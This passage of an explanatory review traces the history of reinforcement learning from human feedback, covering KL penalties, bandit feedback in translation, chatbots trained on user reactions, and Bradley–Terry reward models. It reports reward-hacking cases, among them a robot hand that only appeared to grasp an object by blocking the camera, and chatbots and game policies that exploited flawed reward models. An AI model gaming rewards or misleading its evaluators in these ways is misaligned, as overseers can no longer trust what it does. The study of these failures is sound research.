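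The clip function limits the relative error to 20% in either direction, so β changes by at most 2% per update. If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 15, the 50% error is clipped to 20% and β rises by 2%. At that rate, β doubles in 35 updates. The targets were 10 nats for happy continuations and 6 for vivid ones. For summaries, the team fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

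They also tried training with no penalty, using a reward from a program trained to recognise positive Amazon reviews. The model continued every story opening with the same words, beginning "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The program gave this a 99.97% probability of being positive. Adding only an entropy bonus produced more varied nonsense, such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". The reference model's probabilities were therefore needed to keep the text in English.

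A programming error showed that a model can remain fluent while learning to produce the wrong content. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish, but it also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model still wrote natural language. Because labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the reversed reward favored it, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

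### The penalty as Bayesian updating

The formula for the best policy has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales the result. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior, the factor exp(*r*/β) as the evidence, and the best policy as the posterior.

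The Bayesian interpretation is exact if the reward is the logarithm of a probability. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either of two replies, and the first has a 0.9 chance of being inoffensive and the second a 0.3 chance. With the logarithms of those chances as rewards and β = 1, the best policy writes the first reply with probability 0.75 and the second with probability 0.25. Bayes' rule gives the same probabilities for which reply the reference model wrote, given that the reply is inoffensive.

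Korbak and colleagues used this to explain why reward training damages language models. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on whichever text has the highest reward. They pointed out that even a perfect reward would not prevent this. They defended preserving a model's spread of probabilities against the objection that a person who asks for a translation or a summary may want only the best one, because the spread also indicates how uncertain the model is and the single most likely output is often poor.

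They also argued that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Reward training without a divergence term degrades the text, while some methods outside reinforcement learning that minimise a divergence work about as well as RLHF. On this view, developers should first decide what distribution of text they want, then choose a way to approximate it. One way is to train the model, and another is to sample repeatedly from the unchanged model and discard unacceptable replies.

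The theory is less useful for choosing β. A reward model fitted to people's choices has no natural scale on which β = 1 would be correct, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that their account offers little guidance on such settings. The theory also describes where training would end up if it ran to completion. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) objects that in practice, stopping early at a chosen divergence does about as well as an explicit penalty. It cites work on over-optimisation in which the penalty raised the reward model's score at a given divergence but did not improve true quality.

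### Training recipes since 2025

Reasoning models weakened the case for the KL penalty. Developers train them largely on verifiable rewards, often with GRPO, a relative of PPO that samples several answers to each question and uses their average reward as the baseline. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for this kind of training, left the penalty out. It argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length can move far from its starting point, whereas RLHF is meant to change a model's behaviour while keeping it close. *DAPO* also uses a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise, so it has no reward model and doesn't need to keep the policy near the text that one was trained on.

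Others removed the penalty for more practical reasons. The French company Mistral did so for *Magistral* (2025), its first reasoning model, because the policy diverged substantially under GRPO anyway and the company could not justify the computation the reference model required. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, was developed on two Nvidia H100 processors, which could not hold both the policy and a reference model in memory.

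Mistral reports that training on text maintained or improved Magistral's ability to follow instructions, use tools and interpret images, so dropping the penalty does not necessarily erase a model's other skills. But a reward for correct answers leaves much of the text's quality unmeasured. In preliminary experiments, Mistral's models often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words in one response. Mistral therefore added 0.1 to the reward when the problem, reasoning and answer were all in the same language. This is a return to hand-written rewards, which work only for faults that somebody has noticed. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for research on catalysts, keeps the penalty as a general safeguard against degraded language, drifting formats and outputs that exploit the reward.

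*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength of penalty varies by subject, and that for mathematics a weak penalty or none at all can work best. DeepSeek also corrected how its software estimates the divergence. Many GRPO programs add an estimate called K3 directly to the loss. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.001, the K3 gradient pushes that token's probability up with a weight of 499, while the difference in log-probabilities is only about 6. Tokens the policy rarely produces can therefore make training unstable. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared several versions of the penalty on a model with 7 billion parameters. Subtracting the plain log-probability difference from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues had done, gave better results than K3 in the loss, as did the other versions with an unbiased gradient. Some of the penalty's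 poor reputation in reasoning work may therefore come from how people implemented it.

Researchers also use KL penalties to keep training stable, sometimes measuring the distance from a recent version of the policy instead of the original model. *ReNCE* (2026) does this with the adaptive coefficient of Ziegler and colleagues, starting at 0.001 and aiming for a divergence of 0.01. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO with a reward only at the end of each sequence got worse during training without such a penalty. The models were small and trained from scratch, so they had no pretrained language to preserve.

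A weak penalty may not be enough to keep training stable. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) describes a GRPO run on number puzzles in which the reward crashed to zero around step 900, despite a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 for moving away from the reference model. The researchers attribute this to the penalty limiting the average distance, while a few extreme updates can make training collapse. A sufficiently strong penalty did stabilise training in another setup, which otherwise collapsed within 180 steps.

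*GLM-5* (2026) removed the KL term from the reasoning training of a large open-weight model so that the model would improve faster. The model then went through further stages for other purposes, and the paper found that successive stages could weaken skills learned earlier. To recover them, a final stage uses saved models from the earlier stages as teachers. At each token, the training signal is the log-probability under the teacher minus the log-probability under the policy. This is the per-token KL penalty with its sign reversed, so the final stage consists of the penalty alone, with the teachers as reference models.

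## Learning from users' reactions and ratings, 2015 to 2020

Li, Monroe and colleagues ended their 2016 work on hand-written dialogue rewards by wishing for rewards from real people. Facebook was already letting users rate machine translations from one to five stars, and eBay did the same for translated product titles. Such ratings cost very little to collect because the people giving them are using the product anyway. Between 2015 and 2020, several groups studied whether a model could learn from this feedback, and whether it was better to ask users for their judgment or infer it from their behavior.

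### One score for one output

A person who gives a translation two stars rates only that translation, without supplying a better one or scoring the alternatives. Researchers call this bandit feedback, because a gambler who plays one slot machine, or one-armed bandit, learns only what that machine pays. REINFORCE can train a model with this feedback alone.

Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016) applied the idea to an older, statistical kind of translation system in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, work they first presented in 2015. Such a system lists thousands of candidate translations and ranks them by a weighted sum of features, such as the probability of the English text. At each step, the program sampled one candidate, received its score, and moved the weights away from that candidate's features, moving them further when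 the score was lower. This is REINFORCE without a baseline. Any imperfect translation loses probability when the program samples it, but good translations still gain probability over time because bad ones lose more.

The system had learned from 1.6 million French and English sentence pairs from the European Parliament, and the researchers wanted to adapt it to news commentary. No users took part. Instead, a program simulated their ratings by computing each translation's BLEU score against a reference that the system never saw. Training on 43,194 sentences raised BLEU from 25.79 to 27.05, nearly half of the improvement achieved by a system tuned on news references, which scored 28.54. But the training went over those sentences 100 times, so it used about 4.3 million scores, far more than one person would give to a personal translator.

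They also tried a method that compares two translations of each sentence. It changes the weights slightly in a random direction, translates the sentence with the old and new weights, and keeps the change if the new translation is better. This method reached 27.31. Sokolov and colleagues pointed out that two judgments take twice the effort of one, and that users might not provide them.

A year later, the group got better results with comparisons. In *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback*, Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016) sampled two translations per round and told the learner only which one had the higher BLEU score. On a similar task, this version reached its best result in 115,000 rounds, whereas learning from scores took 370,000. Its final BLEU was also slightly higher, at 27.3 against 26.7, and its updates varied much less from one round to the next. However, the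 simulated feedback was always correct and consistent. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2017) extended bandit learning to neural translation models, again with simulated feedback.

### Noisy ratings and teachers' replies

Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, tried to make the simulation more realistic. People give coarse ratings, such as a number of stars, and they disagree with one another, with some harsher than others. To measure the disagreement, the researchers used 7,200 translated sentences that several Mechanical Turk workers had rated. Workers mostly agreed on very good and very bad translations, but if a translation's average rating was 50 out of 100, individual ratings could easily fall between 20 and 80.

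They then distorted BLEU scores in the same ways and trained models to translate German and Chinese into English, using about 165,000 sentences for each language. Bahdanau and colleagues' critic did not work here because it needed reference translations and a reward for every word. Nguyen and colleagues replaced it with a critic that predicts only the final score from the text so far, and used the prediction as a baseline. With realistic amounts of noise, the models were about as accurate as those trained on clean scores. This is expected if raters are right on average, because random errors cancel out over many sentences. The simulation could not show whether real users are right on average.

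People can also explain what was wrong with an answer. In *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016), Li, Miller and colleagues had a program at Facebook answer questions about short stories and films. A teacher responded with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, with a written reply, or with both. At first the teacher was a simulator, which withheld the reward for half of the correct answers in the main version of the task. Later, Mechanical Turk workers wrote their own questions and replies, such as "Remember the question asked for a genre not name."

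The researchers compared three ways to learn:

- Reward-based imitation trains the model only on the answers that earned a reward, and sometimes tries a random answer to discover new ones.
- REINFORCE also learns from answers that earned nothing.
- Forward prediction uses no reward. The model learns to predict the teacher's reply to each answer. To predict whether "kitchen" will bring praise or a correction, it has to work out where the person in the story is.

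*Dialog-based Language Learning* (2016) had introduced forward prediction with fixed, simulated conversations. On one mixture of tasks, where half of the recorded answers were correct, forward prediction alone scored 46, imitation of rewarded answers scored 63, and the two together scored 72. The replies therefore contained information that the rewards did not. Li and colleagues let the model choose its own answers and found that it kept improving over successive rounds of feedback. Forward prediction could fail if most replies were of one kind, because the model then learned to predict that kind every time. They prevented this by giving each kind of reply equal weight. The model could answer a large batch of questions before each update, so workers did not have to wait for it to learn. However, the questions had correct answers, and the teachers knew that their job was to teach.

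### Star ratings and searches at eBay

In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018), Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues used 148,000 star ratings from real customers, covering 69,412 product titles that eBay had translated from English into Spanish. More than half of the titles had a full five stars.

The researchers asked three bilingual annotators to rate 1,000 of these titles again. The annotators' average ratings did not correlate with the customers' (−0.05). The annotators hardly agreed with one another either (a kappa of 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Three other annotators reviewed 2,000 of the customers' ratings and accepted 42.3% of them. One title, for a packet of bean seeds, had one star from customers and an average of 4.66 from the annotators. Customers may have been rating the photograph, the product or the whole purchase.

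When the team trained a translation model with the stars as its reward, BLEU fell from 28.38 to 28.19. Training on randomised stars gave the same score. The team also fitted a reward model to the stars and trained the translation model on its predictions. The predicted reward rose by 1.49 points, but BLEU barely changed because the reward model greatly overrated translations with serious faults.

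The other signal came from searches on eBay. When a customer types a query in Spanish, eBay translates it into English, finds matching products, and translates their titles into Spanish. If the customer clicks on a title, it probably describes what they were looking for, so a good translation should use the customer's own words. One customer searched for a bicycle lock with the word "candado", but the translated title used "cerradura". The team filtered out unreliable cases, kept 164,065 records (15% of the total), and rewarded the model for each word in a title that matched the query. They combined this reward with the ordinary loss, because otherwise the model would have learned to write only query words.

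| Training | BLEU | Query words matched |
|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 28.38 | 45.96% |
| Star ratings as reward | 28.19 | |
| Randomised star ratings as reward | 28.19 | |
| All translations in the star-rating log, stars ignored | 34.47 | 62.92% |
| All translations in the search log, queries ignored | 34.39 | 63.21% |
| Search log, with a reward for query words | 34.52 | 68.12% |

Almost all of the gain in BLEU came from the logged translations, which eBay's existing system had produced. The new model had not been trained on product titles before. The search reward added only 0.13 BLEU points. It had a clearer effect on the share of query words matched, the quantity it rewarded.

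Kreutzer and colleagues presented the experiment as a success for implicit feedback, which was at least more useful than the star ratings. But the signal was unusually informative. The click only determined which records were logged, and the reward came from the customer's query, which amounts to a few words of reference translation. Signals such as time spent on a page or a cheerful reply don't contain comparable information.

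### Ratings against pairwise choices

The star ratings may have failed because ratings are a poor form of feedback, or only because shoppers are poor raters. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) recruited university students fluent in German and English to judge 400 pairs of translations from TED talks. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations individually on a five-point scale, and fourteen others chose the better translation in each pair or stated no preference. Some items appeared twice, so each student's consistency could be checked.

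The measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance:

| | Five-point ratings | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| The same, adjusted for harsh and lenient raters | 0.28 | |
| Agreement of raters with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Agreement between the most consistent raters | 0.51 (8 people) | 0.39 (5 people) |
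| BLEU after training (27.0 before) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

Students were more consistent with themselves when they chose between two translations than when they rated them, though the difference was not statistically significant. They also found choosing slightly easier. But they had trouble with pairs that were similar or equally bad, and a choice does not show whether both translations are good or both are poor. Researchers can correct for a harsh rater by subtracting that person's average rating, but no such correction exists for choices.

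To train the translation model, the team first fitted one reward model to the ratings and another to the choices. The reward model based on ratings agreed better with an independent measure of translation errors and led to a larger gain in BLEU. Ratings also beat choices when a program simulated both from BLEU scores, so the advantage was not due only to human reliability. A plausible reason is that a rating shows how good a translation is, while a choice shows only which of two is better. Besides the students' feedback, both reward models trained on 90,000 other translations with computed BLEU scores.

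*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), a review of this line of work, used these results to question the turn to pairwise choices. It criticised researchers for promoting them for summarisation and language modelling without evaluating their reliability, and cited agreement figures of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for choices. Those figures cover only the most consistent students, eight for ratings and five for choices. Among all the students, agreement was practically the same for both, so the student study is weak evidence that ratings are more reliable. It is better evidence that people's choices are noisy too, which simulations had missed by assuming a perfect judge.

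### Forty chatbots on a website

A conversation offers many more reactions to learn from than a product title does. Natasha Jaques, who had introduced the KL penalty for text generators in Sequence Tutor, led a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to learn from these reactions. The first version appeared in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019), and *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) revised it with more data.

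The team trained over 40 chatbots on film dialogue and casual conversations from Reddit, and put them on a public website. Visitors could chat about anything and vote replies up or down. By 2020 the log contained 46,061 exchanges, up from 14,232 in the first version. The researchers removed profanity, one-character messages and invalid input, which left 45,179.

They trained new chatbots on this fixed log instead of letting them learn during live conversations, partly for safety, because users can teach a chatbot to be abusive. The researchers cited a chatbot that Microsoft took down in 2016 within 24 hours of its release. The fixed log also let them try many rewards on the same conversations.

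In the first version, the reward combined seven measures with roughly equal weights:

- the sentiment of the user's message, which a program estimated by predicting the emojis that would go with it;
- whether the user's mood improved over the conversation;
- laughter, counted as occurrences of "ha";
- the number of words the user typed;
- the length of the conversation;
- how close the chatbot's reply was in meaning to the user's message;
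- whether the chatbot asked a question, with half a point for a question word and half for a question mark.

For the revision, the team computed 30 possible measures and checked which ones were higher for replies that users had voted up, so the case for implicit signals relied on explicit votes. Conversation length failed this test, and they dropped it. The eight measures they kept included the user's sentiment and laughter, but also four that depended only on the chatbot's own text, such as avoiding repetition.

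### Learning from a fixed log

Jaques and colleagues used Q-learning, as they had for melodies. If writing token *a* after the text *s* earns reward *r* and leads to the text *s*′, the algorithm moves its estimate of the future reward, *Q*(*s*, *a*), towards:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The discount γ, here 0.5, makes later rewards count for less. The maximum tends to be too high when the estimates are uncertain. Suppose two possible next tokens are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The larger estimate is 1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the other, so it averages 0.5. A vocabulary of 20,000 tokens gives many more chances to pick an estimate that is much too high. A model that learns only from a log can't correct these errors by trying the overrated tokens in live conversations, so it comes to prefer text for which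 it has almost no data.

The main remedy was the KL penalty, which here also steered the chatbot towards text that the log was likely to cover. To make the estimates of future reward more cautious, the researchers ran the network that produces them five times, each time with a different random part switched off, and used the lowest result. They also tried Sequence Tutor's Ψ-learning, which replaces the maximum with a smoother function that is less sensitive to a single high estimate.

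Without the penalty, the chatbot exploited the reward for questions by asking one in every turn, and it kept writing until it reached the limit of 30 tokens. It asked one user "where did you say to me?" and gave much the same response when a user thanked it. The question measure checked only for a question word and a question mark, so nonsense could get the highest score. With the penalty, the chatbot wrote recognisable English and became noticeably cheerful and polite, telling one user that it was "so excited to meet new people".

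For the 2020 test, 80 Mechanical Turk workers chatted with the chatbots for at least six turns each and gave 600 sets of ratings. They rated quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7, so the total could range from 5 to 35. The last column below shows how positively people reacted during the chat, in standard deviations from the average.

| Chatbot | Total rating | Users' reactions |
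|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no reinforcement learning | 16.03 | −0.04 |
| Q-learning, no penalty | 8.70 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning, no penalty, cautious estimates | 9.38 | −0.12 |
| Earlier offline method (batch-constrained Q-learning) | 10.17 | −0.20 |
| Q-learning with KL penalty | 12.18 | 0.10 |
| Ψ-learning with KL penalty | 11.30 | 0.25 |

The penalty clearly helped, and the chatbots trained with it drew more positive reactions than the pretrained model. But people rated them much lower. Jaques and colleagues blamed the low ratings on repetition, which they thought came from too little data, and conceded that their rewards did not cover everything that makes a good conversation. As with summarizers trained on ROUGE, training raised the measured reward but lowered people's judgments of quality, although this time the reward came partly from people's reactions.

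### The claim that manual feedback "does not scale"

The 2019 paper argued that having people indicate their preferences by pressing a button or filling in a report "does not scale", and that a chatbot should learn from reactions people give anyway. The paper first said that its experiments showed this, but the revision presented it only as a hypothesis.

Part of their evidence was that people seldom voted, even though the instructions encouraged them to. The rest came from two tests of chatbots that they trained on one reward at a time, always with the KL penalty. The tests used different pretrained models, so the columns below are not directly comparable. A dash means the test did not include that reward.

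| Reward | Total rating, 2019 | Total rating, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 18.59 | 16.03 |
| Users' votes | 13.00 | 14.53 |
| User's sentiment | 15.40 | 14.40 |
| User's laughter | 12.98 | 14.28 |
| Conversation length | 13.57 | – |
| Words typed by the user | 13.70 | – |
| Chatbot asks questions | 14.71 | 14.05 |
| Chatbot avoids repetition | – | 15.48 |

In 2019, the sentiment reward beat votes by 2.4 points. The margin of error on that difference is about 2.2 points, and sentiment was the best of seven alternatives, so chance may explain some of its lead. In 2020, with about three times as much data, votes scored level with sentiment and laughter. The revised paper still reported that implicit signals had outperformed votes. It noted that the sentiment chatbot had the highest quality rating of the three, but its lead was only 2.60 to 2.53, with a margin of error of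 about 0.5 on each score. The best reward in that test was for avoiding repetition, which is not a human reaction. No reward in either test produced a chatbot that people rated above the pretrained model.

The scarcity of votes is stronger evidence, but it applies to optional voting by people busy chatting. Ziegler and colleagues avoided the problem in the same year by paying people to compare outputs, and later chat products had enough users to collect many votes even though voting was rare. The MIT researchers did not measure what a paid judgment would cost or how many a chatbot would need.

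Jaques and colleagues also used the votes directly as the reward, which left most replies without any signal. In the study with the students, Kreutzer and colleagues reached 27.5 BLEU when they trained directly on the 800 ratings and 28.1 when they fitted a reward model first. A reward model can learn from a limited number of judgments and then score any number of new outputs. Christiano and colleagues used one for this purpose in 2017, although the 2019 paper cited their work as an example of button-pressing that does not scale.

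## Learning a reward from comparisons

The MIT group argued in 2019 that collecting feedback by button-press does not scale. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had already estimated the cost of collecting human feedback. People compared short video clips of a program playing a video game. About 5,000 comparisons took roughly five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing for the same run cost about $25. The program needed so few comparisons because it learned from a reward model fitted to them.

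### The Bradley–Terry model

The formula that turns choices into scores dates from 1952, when Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model of paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength *p*, and the probability that item A beats item B is A's share of their combined strength. If each strength is written as *e* to the power of a score *r*, the probability depends only on the difference between the scores:

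$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B} = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Chess ratings work in the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

Researchers mostly use the model in reverse, starting from observed choices and looking for the scores that make those choices most likely. For text, a neural network reads a prompt *x* and a reply *y* and outputs one number, *r*(*x*, *y*). If *y<sub>w</sub>* is the reply a person chose and *y<sub>l</sub>* the one they rejected, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice:

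$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,\,y_w) - r(x,\,y_l))}}$$

Suppose the network scores two replies at 1.2 and 0.4. The difference of 0.8 implies a 69% chance that a person will prefer the first. The loss is 0.37 if the person chooses the first and 1.17 if they choose the second. The less likely choice also produces a larger gradient. Choosing the second reply gives a gradient of magnitude 0.69 that reduces the difference, while choosing the first gives one of magnitude 0.31 that increases it. If many people compare these two replies and 69% choose the first, the gradients cancel on average and the difference stays at 0.8.

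Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction and loss as any other pair 0.8 apart. A single score therefore means nothing by itself, and zero is not a neutral mark. When people only compare replies to the same prompt, their choices also don't show whether the replies to one prompt are better than the replies to another. Doubling both scores raises the predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring reply from 69% to 83%, without changing the ranking. Researchers therefore rescale the scores to suit the reinforcement learning algorithm. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, set the average score of the reference model's replies to 0 and the variance to 1.

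The model makes strong assumptions about people. It puts every item on one scale, so it cannot represent a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It also fixes how preferences combine. If people choose A over B two times in three, and B over C two times in three, the odds multiply to four to one, so under the model they must choose A over C 80% of the time. The model also implies that mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap between scores grows, although a tired person can press the wrong button on an easy pair. It assumes that all judges share the same preferences, so if 69 people firmly prefer one reply and 31 firmly prefer the other, the fitted scores are the same as if all 100 leaned slightly towards the first.

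### Training by approval and by ranking

People were training programs by judging their behaviour years before anyone combined this formula with large neural networks. In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), a person watched a program play Tetris and signalled approval or disapproval of its moves. The program learned to predict the signal from how each move would change the board, and always made the move with the highest predicted signal. It did not treat silence as a judgment, because the trainer might have stopped paying attention.

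Unlike most reinforcement learning, the method did not add up future rewards. Knox and Stone (2009) argued in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that adding them up was unnecessary, because an attentive trainer considers a move's long-term effects before approving it.

By its third game, the program had learned enough from approval to clear about 66 lines on average, while three of the four automated methods in the comparison were still playing at random. It never improved on that average, whereas the best automated method, which practiced against the real score, cleared 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games. In a later test, reported in *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine people each trained a program to play the Atari game *Bowling*. After 15 minutes, every program matched or beat its trainer's average score.

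Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as a program improves, and so give less praise for the same move later on. They had not tested this, but they chose learning methods that could adjust to it.

Rankings don't require a fixed standard. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. One was Riad Akrour's group in France, which was interested in swarms of robots. An expert can't easily write a reward for one robot in a swarm, or demonstrate what it should do, but can often see which of two behaviours is better. In the group's method, the robot showed a behaviour and the expert compared it with the best one so far. The robot then adjusted its scoring function and looked for a behaviour that would score higher. The score was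 a weighted sum of the time the robot spent in different combinations of sensor and motor readings.

*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) reduced the number of questions by choosing each new demonstration according to how much the expert's answer was expected to help find a better behaviour. A couple of dozen rankings were enough in simulations of a car climbing a hill and of cancer treatment. Another group, including Weiwei Cheng and Johannes Fürnkranz, ranked single actions instead of whole behaviours. Their method tried each action in a given situation, followed the current policy to the end, and compared the outcomes. They published a formal framework for the approach in 2012.

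### Video clips of robots and games

These earlier methods relied on simple scoring functions, often with features that people had designed. Christiano and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, used neural networks for both the reward model and the policy. They ran three processes in parallel:

1. The policy acts in a game or simulation, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to increase the predicted reward.
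2. A program takes pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell".
3. The reward model trains on the answers, and the first process uses the updated model.

The reward model scores each moment of a clip, and the clip's total score goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. The researchers counted a tie as half a choice for each clip and discarded "can't tell" answers. Because they asked about clips instead of whole games, they could collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as in Akrour's experiments with less than ten times as much human time.

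To allow for careless answers, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) assumes that people respond at random 10% of the time. If *P* is the Bradley–Terry probability, the model instead predicts 0.9*P* + 0.05, which never falls below 5%. A wrong answer on a pair with a score gap of 10 then adds about 3 to the loss instead of 10, so it distorts the scores much less.

The team trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalised predictions. To choose which pairs to show people, they drew ten times as many as they needed and selected those on which the three models disagreed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

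To check the results, the researchers used tasks that already had a reward function and hid it from the policy. In the Atari games, they also blacked out the score on the screen. They tested both human judges and a synthetic judge, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. Then they taught three behaviours that had no reward function.

| Task | Human judges | Comparisons | Result |
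|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | Mostly contractors | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | Contractors | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning in most games, often short of training on the true score |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | The researchers | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| A two-legged robot moving on one leg | The researchers | 800 | Moves forward on one leg |
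| Driving level with other cars in *Enduro* | The researchers | About 1,300 | Level for much of the time, but confused by changes of background |

In the robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful, except in one task where they were more useful. In that task, the researchers had told contractors to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot stood upright, which helped it learn to move. In *Enduro*, a racing game, contractors gave credit for any progress towards passing another car. The policy learned more from this than from the true score, which an untrained policy rarely raises by chance. In *Q\*bert*, the policy trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow. Each result with human judges comes from a single run, so small differences from the synthetic results mean little.

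The backflip is the best argument for learning a reward from comparisons, since people recognise one at once but have trouble describing it in a formula. Judging a simulated robot's attempts took less than an hour, during which the robot accumulated about 70 hours of practice. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for backflips by hand. That function worked, but the backflip it produced was less elegant.

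### Errors in the judge and errors in the model

OpenAI's post also describes a failure that the paper leaves out. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The human judges approved, and training reinforced this behavior. The reward model had correctly learned what the judges would choose, so more comparisons from the same camera would only have confirmed the mistake. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that the judges could see depth.

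A reward model can be wrong even when the human comparisons it learned from are right. In *Pong*, when the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win them, and kept up the same rally endlessly. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explains that the policy later reached situations nobody had judged, where the reward model's estimates could be too high. Collecting new comparisons throughout training corrects these errors, because people soon see the odd behaviour in the clips and reject it.

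### Adding demonstrations

Comparisons are also of little use if the policy never does anything worth choosing. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring, so clips of an untrained policy are almost all equally bad. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) therefore first trained the policy to imitate recordings of an expert game tester. They then collected comparisons of its play, fitted a reward model, and improved the policy by reinforcement learning. InstructGPT later followed the same order for language, training on example answers first and comparisons second.

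The researchers tested nine games with up to 6,800 comparisons each, mostly from a synthetic judge. With about 1,000 comparisons, combining demonstrations and comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Training on comparisons alone made no progress in *Montezuma's Revenge* or *Private Eye*. In most experiments, demonstrations halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. The researchers also generated comparisons automatically by pairing clips of the expert with clips of the early policy and marking the expert's as better. This helped in games that were hard to explore but hurt in *Breakout*, where the expert had not used the best strategy, tunneling through the wall of bricks.

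Human judges did clearly worse than the synthetic one in three games. Between 5% and 10% of their answers were mistakes, and they also judged play by standards that differed from the game's scoring. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not penalise death, and the policy became passive. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, they put hitting the ball ahead of scoring, so the policy could sometimes get more reward by missing the ball and then making an easy hit on the restart.

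Ibarz and colleagues then froze the reward models from their most successful runs and used them to train new policies from scratch. Training with a frozen model never worked significantly better than training with one that was still learning, and in three games it worked much worse. The predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed, because the new policies found flaws in the reward models that the original policies had not exploited. They found lasting failures of this kind only with frozen models. They also dropped the three-model ensemble, since choosing questions by the models' disagreement was no better than choosing at random and slowed training.

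### Why comparisons and not scores

A score from 1 to 10 can carry more information than a choice between two options, but Christiano and colleagues preferred choices because they found that people made choices much more consistently than they gave scores, especially for robot movements. To remove the effect of human inconsistency, they also fitted one reward model to a synthetic judge's choices and another to the exact total reward of each clip. The choices worked much better in the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the exact numbers were hard to predict. Neither was consistently better in the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign.

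Ziegler and colleagues first had labelers rate text from 1 to 10, but they abandoned this approach. Good labelers often used the scale differently, so their ratings needed adjusting before they could be combined. Careless work was also harder to detect, because if most scores fell on a few values, such as 7 and 8, a worker could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Ratings also tended to drift during training as labelers got used to the changing policy's output, which is close to what Knox and Stone had suspected. If a 7 late in training stands for a better text than a 7 at the start, a reward model trained on both receives contradictory data. A labeler who compares two texts side by side applies the same standard to both, even if that standard changes from day to day.

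They asked labelers to pick the best of four texts instead, which spreads the effort of reading the prompt over more options. The Bradley–Terry formula extends to this case by adding terms to the denominator. The probability of choosing text *b* is:

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r(x,\,y_b)}}{e^{r(x,\,y_0)} + e^{r(x,\,y_1)} + e^{r(x,\,y_2)} + e^{r(x,\,y_3)}}$$

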